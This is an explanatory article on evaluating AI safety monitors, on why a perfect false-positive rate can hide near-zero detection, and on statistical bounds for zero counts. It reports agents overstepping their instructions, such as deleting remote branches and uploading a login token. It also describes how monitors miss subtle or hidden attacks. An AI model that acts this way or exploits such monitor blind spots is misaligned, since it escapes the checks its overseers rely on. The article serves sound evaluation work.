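# Why a perfect false-positive rate can come from a monitor that detects almost nothing

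## What does a false-positive rate measure, and what does it leave out?

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that reads what an AI system has written or done and decides whether to flag it as bad behaviour. It may be a list of rules, a trained classifier, a probe (a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activations) or a second language model with instructions about what to look for. It may read a full transcript, including the AI system's reasoning and every command it ran, or a single action the system is about to take. A flag, which other writers call an alert or a detection, means that the monitor has classified the case as bad.

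*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common kind of monitor, a language model that receives a task and another model's solution and answers whether the solution contains misbehaviour, such as insecure code or a trick that satisfies the grader without doing the task. Other monitors check actions before they run. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks the riskier actions and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of what the company wants to stop: an agent once deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

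Evaluators test a monitor on cases they already know to be harmless or harmful. One figure they report is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. A monitor that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero, so a perfect rate doesn't show that a monitor can detect harmful cases.

### What a false alarm costs

The main reason for evaluators to care about false alarms is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve too many actions stop paying attention to what they approve. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that test computer systems for security holes, explains that each false positive adds to this fatigue by sending a legitimate action to a human for approval.

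Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some evidence for that fatigue. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which the agent asked permission for its actions, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code. The prompts were also routine permission requests, not occasional false alarms from a monitor. Still, the decline is consistent with fatigue from repeated approvals.

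False positives also block harmless work, and how much they disrupt it depends on what happens after a flag. In auto mode, a false positive usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns that the classifier refused the action and looks for another way. A human steps in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic concedes that even its 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false positive ended the session. At that rate, a session with 250 harmless actions would have one wrongful block on average.

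So a low false-positive rate is a real virtue in a monitor. The trouble starts when evaluators report it alone.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose that an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts with reference labels, meaning verdicts that the evaluator treats as the truth. According to the labels, 20 transcripts contain bad behaviour and 980 do not. The 20 are the positive cases ("positive" as in a medical test, where the word means that the condition is present) and the 980 are the benign cases. An invented monitor, Monitor C, flags 26 of the transcripts and is right about 16 of them. Every transcript then falls into one of four cells:

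| | Positive cases | Benign cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor C flags | 16 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 26 |
| Monitor C does not flag | 4 false negatives (FN) | 970 true negatives (TN) | 974 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

All the basic rates are fractions of these counts. They differ mainly in what stands below the line.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
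| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of benign cases that the monitor flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 980 = 1.02% |
| Recall | share of positive cases that the monitor flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Precision | share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 16 / 26 = 61.5% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 10 / 26 = 38.5% |
| Base rate | share of all cases that are positive | (TP + FN) / all cases | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
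| Flag rate | share of all cases that the monitor flags | (TP + FP) / all cases | 26 / 1,000 = 2.6% |

Recall is also called the true-positive rate or the detection rate, and the base rate is also called prevalence. Many papers instead report one minus recall, the share of positive cases that the monitor misses, which is 20% for Monitor C. Yang and colleagues call this share the miss rate, and Anthropic calls it the false-negative rate.

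The FPR uses only the benign column of the first table, so it doesn't depend on how many of the 20 positive transcripts a monitor catches. If Monitor C had missed all 20 and raised the same ten false alarms, its FPR would still be 1.02%. False alarms don't affect recall, which uses only the positive column. Precision and the FDR depend on how common positive cases are, because they use every case the monitor flagged, from both columns.

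The test designer often chooses how common misbehaviour is in the test set. Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign counterpart, so their base rate is 50%, compared with 2% in the invented test set. The designer also decides what counts as benign. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies guards that decide when to refer an agent's action to a human, uses 125 hand-labelled actions: 42 safe, 52 that call for approval and 31 that the guard should block. Its false-alarm rate is the share of the 42 safe actions that the guard refers to a human. Counting the 52 actions that call for approval as benign would change the FPR, even though the guard's decisions stayed the same.

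Many monitors give each case a suspicion score and flag the case if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can remove flags but not add them, so the number of false positives and the number of true positives each fall or stay the same.

Auto mode shows a similar trade-off, though its designers changed the classifier's instructions rather than a threshold. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It had an FPR of 8.5% on a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and it missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A second stage then re-examines the flagged actions with more careful reasoning. With both stages running, the FPR drops to 0.4%, but the share of misses rises to 17%, or about nine of the 52. Anthropic reports the two figures side by side, with the sample sizes, and calls the 17% "the honest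 number". Someone who saw only the drop in FPR would not know that adding the second stage also increased the misses.

Outside a prepared test set, some of the four cells are harder to fill than others. Staff who review a monitor's flags find out which were right, so they learn TP and FP through their ordinary work. Nobody routinely reads the transcripts that the monitor let pass, which include the false negatives. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI, which monitors its own coding agents, has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real-world traffic. This difficulty is probably part of why figures for false alarms so often appear without figures for misses.

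### Four monitors on one test set

Three more invented monitors read the same 1,000 transcripts. Monitor A never flags anything. It could be a broken script that returns "no problem" for every input. Monitor B flags two transcripts, both correctly. Monitor D flags every transcript. A and D are degenerate monitors, meaning their output does not depend on the transcript.

| Monitor | Flags | TP | FP | FN | TN | FPR | Recall | Precision |
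|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 980 | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| C | 26 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 970 | 1.02% | 80% | 61.5% |
| D | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Ranked by FPR alone, A and B tie for first, C comes next, and D is last. A buyer who relied on that ranking would choose a monitor that finds nothing, or almost nothing, over C, which finds 16 of the 20 bad transcripts. With C, somebody has to read and dismiss ten harmless transcripts, but for most purposes the extra detections are well worth that work.

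Weather forecasters know this problem well, because a forecast of rain is a kind of flag. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns in its guide to checking forecasts that a forecaster can artificially improve the false-positive rate by issuing fewer "yes" forecasts. This works because there can never be more false positives than flags.

Ranking monitors by recall alone misleads in the opposite direction and puts Monitor D first. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement comes close to reporting recall alone. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers themselves had blocked 13.6%. But Anthropic published no new FPR beside the 89%, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% alone can't rule out that auto mode is such a classifier, but two other figures do. At one customer,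 only about 10% of sessions contained any refusal, and the earlier engineering post had put the FPR at 0.4%.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tests whether monitors do better when their rules come with examples and counterexamples. For one model, Jev 1.14, adding them raised recall from 89.3% to 98.2% and lowered the FPR, which the paper calls the rate of "unnecessary interruptions", from 30.6% to 4.8%. Because the paper states that the FPR was measured on 252 clean actions, readers can calculate that false alarms fell from about 77 to about 12. The result needs confirmation elsewhere, since Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve, and the test actions are synthetic, but the model clearly did not lower its FPR by detecting less.

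### Two quantities under one name

So far "false-positive rate" has meant the share of benign cases that a monitor flags. Some writers use the term for the share of flags that are wrong, which is the FDR. Monitor C flagged ten of 980 benign transcripts, a false-positive rate of 1.02%, but it raised only 26 flags in total, so its FDR is 38.5%. A reviewer who is told that C has a "false-positive rate of 1%" might expect one flag in a hundred to be a false alarm, when more than one in three is.

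A likely example comes from software security. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that Claude Code found 46 vulnerabilities, with a "14% true positive rate" and an "86% false positive rate". These figures add up to 100%, as precision and the FDR always do. Recall and the FPR need not, because they are shares of different groups (for Monitor C they add up to about 81%). Semgrep therefore almost certainly means that 14% of the reported findings were real and 86% were not. Calculating recall, as defined in the table above, would require a count of every vulnerability in the applications, including those nobody has found. Calculating the FPR would require a count of every place in the code where a vulnerability could have been but was not, and it is hard to say what that number would be.

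Semgrep's terminology is forgivable, since the statistical literature is no more consistent. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (Rosenblatt, 2013) has a glossary for researchers who test many hypotheses at once, which lists "False Positives Rate" and "False Alarm Rate" as alternative names for the FDR. *P-values* (2016) suggests that the usage persists because people who speak of an error rate usually mean the FDR. That seems right, since someone who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

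Meteorologists distinguish the false alarm *rate*, the share of dry days for which the forecaster predicted rain, from the false alarm *ratio*, the share of rain forecasts that were not followed by rain. The names are so similar that even researchers confuse them. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three warnings in four were wrong. Two years later they published a correction, *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), because the word should have been "ratio". They also surveyed articles in the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They advised authors to state explicitly how they calculate each statistic. If a paper doesn't give the denominator, the reader can't tell which of the two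 quantities it reports.

Reporting the FDR instead would not solve the problem, because its formula, like the FPR's, leaves out false negatives. Monitor B missed 18 of the 20 bad transcripts, but both of its flags were correct, so its FDR is 0%, the same as its FPR. Monitor A made no flags, so its FDR is zero divided by zero. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no predictions, leaves the FDR undefined in that case. Rosenblatt instead counts no discoveries as no errors, which gives Monitor A a perfect score again. He acknowledges that a researcher who never claims a discovery trivially keeps all of these error rates under control.

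## Why does a monitor that rarely flags score so well?

Since a monitor can't have more false positives than flags, the number of flags sets a ceiling on the false-positive rate. If F is the number of flags, then FP ≤ F, and dividing both sides by the number of benign cases gives:

FPR = FP / benign cases ≤ F / benign cases

If both of Monitor B's flags had been wrong, its FPR would still have been only 2/980, or 0.20%. On this test set, any monitor that raises nine or fewer flags has an FPR below 1%, even if all of them are wrong.

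Recall has a similar ceiling, F divided by the number of positive cases. For Monitor B that is 2/20, or 10%, which B reached. Benign transcripts far outnumber positive ones, so each additional wrong flag raises the FPR by only 0.1 percentage points, while each additional correct flag raises recall by 5.

A monitor much like B appears in a published comparison. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners for "skill files", documents containing instructions that users download for their coding agents and in which attackers can hide commands. The test set had 1,500 benign files and 150 malicious ones. Cisco's SkillScanner, with a language model added, had an FPR of 0.73%, lower than the 1.13% of the paper's own tool. But it raised only 38 flags, so its FPR could not have exceeded 38/1,500, or about 2.5%. It found 27 of the malicious files (18%), while the paper's tool found 77%.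 The paper attributes the scanner's few false alarms to "a detector that rarely fires". The researchers were comparing a rival with their own tool, but the counts they published support this explanation.

The same ceiling follows from an identity that connects four of the basic rates:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The first term is the share of all cases that are flagged correctly, and the second is the share flagged wrongly. For Monitor C, the sum is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.0102, or 0.016 + 0.010, which gives its flag rate of 2.6%. Since neither term can be negative, the second can't exceed the flag rate, so FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − base rate). For Monitor B, this limit is 0.002/0.98, or 0.20% again.

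In live use, operators usually know only the flag rate, the left side of this identity. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for screening what AI agents do, warns that the shares of allowed and blocked interactions are not estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates, which require cases with known labels. A flag rate of exactly zero is more informative. Both terms on the right must then be zero, so the monitor missed any bad behaviour that occurred.

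### Restraint and skill

A monitor that flags each transcript at random with probability f, regardless of content, will on average flag a share f of the benign transcripts and the same share of the bad ones. Its expected FPR and expected recall are therefore both f. If f is 1%, its expected FPR is 1%, slightly better than Monitor C's 1.02%. Its expected recall is also 1%, so on most runs it would find none of the 20 bad transcripts.

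A low FPR therefore shows only that a monitor rarely flags. Its skill is measured by the gap between recall and FPR, because random flagging raises or lowers both together. The gap is zero for Monitors A and D, 10 percentage points for B and about 79 for C. Monitor B's two flags both landed on bad transcripts, which would happen by chance only about once in 2,600 attempts. This suggests B has some skill, but it flags too rarely to be of much use.

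Some real monitors are close to random. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that a Cisco scanner for the servers that supply AI agents with tools flagged 15.9% of 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of 1,140 sessions in which none did. Flagging 16% of sessions at random would have done about as well. Flagging only 1% at random would give a respectable-looking FPR of about 1%, but would also catch only about 1% of attacks.

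The gap between recall and FPR is also small for a monitor that flags nearly everything. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of language models that look for errors in reasoning, one monitor flagged 94.5% of the cases it read. Its recall was 97.2% and its FPR was 92.2%, a gap of five points.

Developers can also cap the FPR by design. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used labelled cases to choose thresholds that keep the FPR under a chosen cap. In one experiment, monitors looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems using either the verdict of a separate model trained to check reasoning steps or the solver's own confidence in the words it produced. With the cap near 30%, monitors using the separate model's verdict caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using the solver's confidence caught about half. A buyer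 who knew only that a monitor stayed under the cap could not tell which signal it used.

### Raising the threshold

The four invented monitors could be a single monitor at four thresholds. With the threshold below every suspicion score, it flags everything, like Monitor D. Raising the threshold might leave the 26 flags of Monitor C, then the two flags of Monitor B, and finally no flags, like Monitor A. As the threshold rises, the FPR falls from 100% to 1.02% and then to zero, while recall falls from 100% to 80%, then 10%, then zero. Precision rises from 2% to 61.5% to 100%, and is undefined when the monitor flags nothing.

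SkillScanner without the language model gives a real example, because it sorts its findings into levels of severity and a user can choose the lowest level that counts as a flag. Yang, Fu and colleagues report the rates at five settings, from which the number of flags follows:

| Lowest severity that counts as a flag | Flags | FPR | Recall | Precision | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
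| Info | 1,420 | 86.5% | 82.0% | 8.7% | −4.5 points |
| Low | 352 | 18.7% | 48.0% | 20.5% | 29.3 points |
| Medium | 332 | 17.4% | 47.3% | 21.4% | 29.9 points |
| High | 29 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 34.5% | 5.4 points |
| Critical | 16 | 0.6% | 4.7% | 43.8% | 4.1 points |

By FPR alone, "critical" is the best of the five settings, although it finds only seven of the 150 malicious files. The gap between recall and FPR is widest at "medium". The paper describes even that setting as unusable because it flags 261 harmless files. But moving to "critical" removes most of the detections along with the false alarms.

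Precision rises at every step of the table but doesn't get close to 100%. It would do so only if the FPR shrank much faster than recall. This happens under a common textbook assumption, that the scores of benign and positive cases each follow a bell curve. If the curves are centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1, raising the threshold from 2 to 4 cuts recall from 50% to 2.3% and the FPR from 2.3% to 0.003%. At a base rate of 2%, precision rises from 31% to 94%. A monitor that has almost stopped flagging can therefore have both an excellent FPR and excellent precision. The assumption fails if some harmless cases look as suspicious as the worst harmful ones, which seems to be SkillScanner's problem.

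Engineers usually draw such a sweep as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against FPR with one point for each threshold. Random flagging gives the diagonal, where recall equals FPR. Every detector's curve, from the best to the worst, starts at (0,0), where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends at (1,1), where it flags everything. Monitor A is at (0,0), and any monitor with an adjustable threshold can reach the same FPR of zero by raising its threshold far enough.

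Finding a threshold with a low FPR doesn't require any positive cases. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. If the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches, an innocent person has about a 0.023% chance of being flagged. With a threshold of ten matches, the same formula gives about 3.2%. Pollanen explicitly leaves the detection of real targets out of the analysis, since the false-alarm figures don't depend on it.

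A strict cap on false alarms can abruptly reduce a monitor to flagging almost nothing. In the study of tool servers, a language model called Qwen caught 73.2% of the attacks at an FPR of 7.3%. But many sessions had exactly the same confidence score, and a threshold can't separate tied sessions. To keep the FPR under 5%, the evaluators had to leave a whole block of them unflagged, and recall fell to 0.7%, or about five of the 731 attacks.

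Too little calibration data can have the same effect. One method that Schirmer and colleagues use adds a safety margin of 1/(n + 1) to the measured false-alarm rate, where n is the number of calibration cases. With fewer than 99 cases, the margin alone exceeds 1%, so no threshold can bring the adjusted rate under a 1% cap, although the actual rate of a monitor that never flags would still stay under it. In both situations, the warning sign is a measured FPR far below the cap and very few flags.

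### Thresholds carried to new data

A threshold that works on one dataset can leave a monitor flagging almost nothing on another. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of records of AI agents using tools. In some records, instructions planted in what the agent read had hijacked it. One detector was a simple text classifier that weighs words and pairs of words, with its threshold set to flag 80% of the attacked records in the training data. On AgentDrift's test set, it caught 76.3% of 831 attacked records and flagged none of the 825 others.

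They next ran it, with the same threshold, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models. The classifier flagged none of the 392 benign runs and none of the 2,294 hijacked ones. Its FPR was 0% on both benchmarks, but its recall fell from 76.3% to 0%. They had also planned to test a prediction that another monitor would flag fewer failed attacks than this classifier. Because the classifier flagged none, that was impossible, and they had to choose a different comparison.

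The classifier had learned artifacts of how AgentDrift was made. Its strongest sign of a harmless record was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training records but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. A second detector used counts of tool calls and features such as the length of the record. On AgentDojo it flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, as a random monitor might. Neither detector ranked hijacked runs above benign ones better than chance, but anyone comparing only their FPRs would prefer the silent classifier, at 0%, to the second detector, at 22.4%.

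Evaluators can recognise this fault by counting the flags on the new data, then comparing the scores of known positive and benign cases from the new setting. If the positive cases still score higher, a lower threshold can restore detection. If they don't, as happened here, lowering the threshold only produces random flags. The hijacked runs were detectable, because the same kind of classifier separated them almost perfectly from the benign ones when trained on AgentDojo. But it relied largely on a few fixed attack phrases, so it might well flag almost nothing on the next benchmark too.

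### Targets that are too narrow

A monitor can also flag few files because it looks for too little. Yang, Fu and colleagues built a tool around a list of 530 text patterns. By default, a file that matches none of them passes as safe without reaching the language model that makes the final decision. The patterns match 135 of the 150 malicious files, so the tool can't find the other 15, however good its language model is. The researchers link some of its misses to tricks the patterns don't cover, such as text hidden in invisible characters.

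Trained classifiers can have the same weakness without any visible list. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests four safety classifiers on 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions with the same intent and increasingly blunt wording. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to give an FPR of 1% on ordinary conversations and did not change it. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier, flagged 15% of the mildest versions and 94% of the bluntest. Its FPR stayed at 1% because the harmless conversations had not changed.

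*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the classifier WildGuard on instructions to robots. WildGuard flagged none of the harmless instructions and 98% of the bluntly harmful ones, but it flagged none at the two subtler levels, where the harm was implied. Each group had only about 50 instructions, but the difference is far too large to be noise. An evaluator who tested only blunt examples would have concluded that WildGuard was nearly perfect.

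The remedy is to write the same bad behaviour in several ways and measure recall separately for each. If the monitor is a list of rules, recording which rule caught each positive case also helps, since a type of attack that no rule has caught may be one the list doesn't cover.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

Some monitors raise many false alarms at first, then flag rarely after people have maintained them for a while. When a rule raises too many false alarms, people usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer flags. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) measured what happens to these exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public repository of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. These rules are for monitoring computers, not AI systems, but anyone who maintains a rule-based monitor faces the same pressure from false alarms.

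Of 8,234 revisions over nine years, 1,642 added exclusions and 304 withdrew them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years later. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended with more exclusions than they started with.

One rule flags programs that load a Windows library for handling backup copies, as ransomware does before it encrypts a disk. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded every program in the standard "Program Files" folders. They left a comment asking users to replace this broad exclusion with the exact applications they run. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

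The paper suggests that maintainers review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion removes the event that would have led someone to reconsider it. The paper did not measure this, but the explanation fits the data. About three quarters of the withdrawals came within a year, and exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones covering a type of attack.

The counts come from an automatic test that compares successive versions of each rule. To validate it, one of the authors labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the test's results. He agreed with 83% of the additions it had detected, and the authors estimate that it finds 91% of all additions. But he couldn't decide 27 of the 120 cases, which they left out of both figures, and there was no second rater. The absolute counts are therefore rough, but it would take a lot of error to explain a ratio of more than five to one,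 and the authors expect the mistakes they know of to understate it. The study can't show how many exclusions were mistakes, because that depends on the computers where the rules run.

A team can check whether exclusions have stopped a rule from working by keeping the positive cases it once caught and rerunning them after every new exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would review a backlog of old exclusions by starting with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy, such as by choosing a file name. They found 657 such entries among the 5,336 file-path entries they examined.

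### Missing verdicts

The last cause is outside the monitor, in the script that extracts a verdict from the language model's free-text answer. *When the Ruler is Broken* (Garware and Zisad, 2026) studied a small model that sorts security logs by type of threat. The script looked for a field named "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type", with a space. The script found no threat labels and raised no error, and the model's measured accuracy was 0%. A more tolerant script gave 76% on the same 50 outputs.

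In that evaluation, a missing answer counted as wrong, so the fault produced an alarming score. If a script instead counts missing verdicts as "no flag", the same fault makes any monitor score like Monitor A, with an FPR of 0% that looks like a good result.

Abbasi and colleagues used the opposite default, counting as flags both the model's refusals and any outputs the script couldn't read. One of their monitors, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused 174 times on AgentDojo. Excluding those refusals lowered its FPR from 3.8% to 2.8%, although the monitor hadn't changed. Both defaults affect the score, so evaluators need to count failed outputs separately from flags and passes.

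Two further checks are easy to run. The first is to send an obviously bad case through the whole pipeline and see whether it gets flagged. The second is to compare fields within the same outputs, which is how Garware and Zisad located their fault. Their model also rated the severity of each threat, and its accuracy on severity was 58% under both scripts. If the model had stopped working, it would probably have failed on both fields.

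## How much can zero false positives prove?

A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of benign cases will still raise no false alarms on 50 benign cases more than a third of the time. Even when the monitor and its scripts work properly, a count of zero therefore shows only that the FPR is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. The limit depends on how many benign cases the monitor read.

### The highest rate that fits a zero

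Suppose that a monitor flags each benign case with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. It leaves one case unflagged with probability 1 − p, and all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean result has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

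If the true FPR were above this bound, fewer than one test in 20 would end with no false positives.

The equation can be solved approximately without a calculator. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so −np ≈ −3, or p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples of more than 30.

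| Result | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 77.6% | 150% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 0 of 980 | 0.31% | 0.31% |

The shortcut is very accurate for 980 harmless inputs and reasonably accurate for 50, but it gives an absurd result for 2. The middle row applies to WildGuard, the classifier that flagged none of about 50 harmless instructions to robots. Its true FPR could still be nearly 6%, or about one false alarm for every 17 such instructions.

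The confidence interval that most textbooks teach first doesn't work when the measured rate is zero. The interval is the measured rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). At a rate of zero, the square root is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 50 cases are enough to establish the rate exactly. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article about the adverse effects of medical tests and treatments, notes that the common approximate methods can't be applied when no events have occurred, and that researchers often report no interval at all.

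### Monitor B's two zeros

Monitor B raised no false alarms on 980 benign transcripts, so its FPR is at most 0.31%. Both of its flags were correct, so its FDR is at most 77.6%. Both measured rates are 0%, but the data only show that the FPR is low. In a larger sample, B's flags might nearly all be right, or three in four might be wrong. Monitor A has the same FPR bound, but it made no flags, so the data put no limit on its FDR.

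The difference between an FPR of zero and one of almost zero can matter a great deal. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a new test for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The test had screened 13,000 babies without a positive result when it flagged Casey, one author's daughter. If the test detects every real case, an FPR of exactly zero would mean that Casey certainly had the disorder. Her chance of having it would be 4.9% with an FPR of 1 in 13,000, and 1.7% at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000. The 13,000 negative results are compatible with all three rates. Casey did not have the disorder, so her result was the test's first false positive.

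A range from 1.7% to 100% is not much use to a parent, so Smith and colleagues combined the data with a prior, an estimate of the FPR from before the screening. In the form they used, a prior works like an imaginary earlier test with r′ false positives in n′ cases. After r real false positives in n real cases, the new estimate is:

(r′ + r) / (n′ + n)

Their main prior put the false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000. The 13,000 clean results lowered this to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Two other plausible priors led to rates of 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000, which gave Casey chances of about 1% and 11%.

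The same formula shows that B's 980 benign transcripts constrain its FPR much more than its two flags constrain its FDR. A pessimist might start with an estimate of 1 in 2 for any error rate, and an optimist with 1 in 100. After 980 benign transcripts without a false alarm, the pessimist puts B's FPR at 1/982 and the optimist at 1/1,080, both about 0.1%. After two correct flags, the pessimist puts B's FDR at 1/4, or 25%, and the optimist at 1/102, or about 1%, so the FDR estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

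### Recall from 20 positive cases

Test sets often contain far fewer positive cases than benign ones, which makes recall harder to measure than the FPR. Monitor B caught two of 20 positive cases, so the exact two-sided 95% interval for its recall runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. A monitor with a recall of 1.2% would catch two or more of the 20 only 2.5% of the time, and one with a recall of 31.7% would catch two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval is about 30 percentage points wide, roughly a hundred times as wide as the range of FPRs consistent with B's results on the benign transcripts.

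Monitor C caught 16 of 20, and its interval runs from 56% to 94%. Since B's and C's intervals don't overlap, 20 positive cases are enough to show that C catches more than B. But C could still be missing anywhere from 6% to 44% of bad transcripts.

Published miss rates often come from samples not much larger than this. Auto mode's 17% miss rate was measured on 52 actions, which gives an exact confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Abbasi and colleagues had 831 attacked records, so their text classifier's recall of 76.3% has a narrower interval, about 73% to 79%.

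### Comparing two small counts

Suppose that one monitor raises no false alarms on 50 benign cases and a rival raises two. A ranking by FPR puts the clean monitor first, at 0% against 4%. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It takes the two false alarms as given and asks how they might have fallen among the 100 verdicts if both monitors were equally prone to them. The probability that both fall among the rival's 50 verdicts is:

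(50 × 49) / (100 × 99) = 24.7%

Both false alarms could just as easily have come from the other monitor, which would have been an equally uneven split. Adding the probabilities of these two outcomes gives a p-value of 0.49, so two identical monitors that produce two false alarms between them would split them this unevenly about half the time. If both monitors read the same 50 cases, a test that compares their verdicts case by case gives nearly the same p-value.

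The p-value would fall below the customary 0.05 only if the rival raised at least six false alarms, an FPR of 12%. But a high p-value doesn't show that the monitors are equally good. The exact interval for two false alarms out of 50 is 0.5% to 13.7%, so the rival could be much worse than the clean monitor or no worse at all.

With 980 benign cases, the test is much more sensitive. Monitor C raised ten false alarms and B raised none. If the two were equally prone to false alarms, all ten would come from the same monitor only about one time in 500, so B does raise fewer false alarms than C.

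A clean result is weaker evidence when evaluators try many monitors and report the best one. A monitor with a true FPR of 6% has a 4.5% chance of a clean result on 50 cases. If an evaluator tries 20 such monitors, or 20 versions of one monitor's instructions, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a clean result is about 60%. The 5.8% bound holds for a monitor that the evaluator picked before the test, but it is too low for the best of 20.

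### A published zero with its limits

Abbasi and colleagues give a good example of how to report a false-positive rate (FPR) of zero, because they include bounds with their estimates. Their text classifier raised no false alarms on AgentDrift's 825 negative records. Their results table lists an FPR of 0.000 (≤ 0.004) and, assuming 2% of sessions are attacked, a precision of 1.000 (≥ 0.771).

The limit on the FPR is an exact bound. For 0 of 825, the one-sided formula gives 0.36%. A two-sided interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 and gives 0.45%. Both round to 0.004. For most of their other figures, the researchers used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test records and recalculates the rate for each. The bootstrap would have failed here, as the textbook interval does, because every sample drawn from 825 unflagged records has an FPR of zero.

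The limit on precision takes another step. About half of the records in the test set were attacked, and all of the classifier's 634 or so flags were correct. To find out what would happen at an attack rate of 2%, imagine 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are attacked and 980 are not, the same mix as in the invented test set. With a recall of 76.3%, the classifier would correctly flag 15.3 sessions on average. With an FPR of 0.45%, the highest that the two-sided interval allows, it would also flag 4.4 harmless ones. Its precision would then be:

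15.3 / (15.3 + 4.4) = 78%

The one-sided bound would give 81%. The printed figure of 77.1% is slightly lower than both estimates, probably because the researchers also allowed for error in the recall. Using the lower end of the recall interval, about 73%, gives roughly 77%. The table therefore shows that a detector that never raised a false alarm in testing might still be wrong in more than one alert in five at this attack rate.

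Limits calculated in this way can be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism, since the worst cases for the FPR and recall are unlikely to occur together. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) also warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the rate. The 0.771 is best read as a floor on the classifier's precision rather than an estimate of it.

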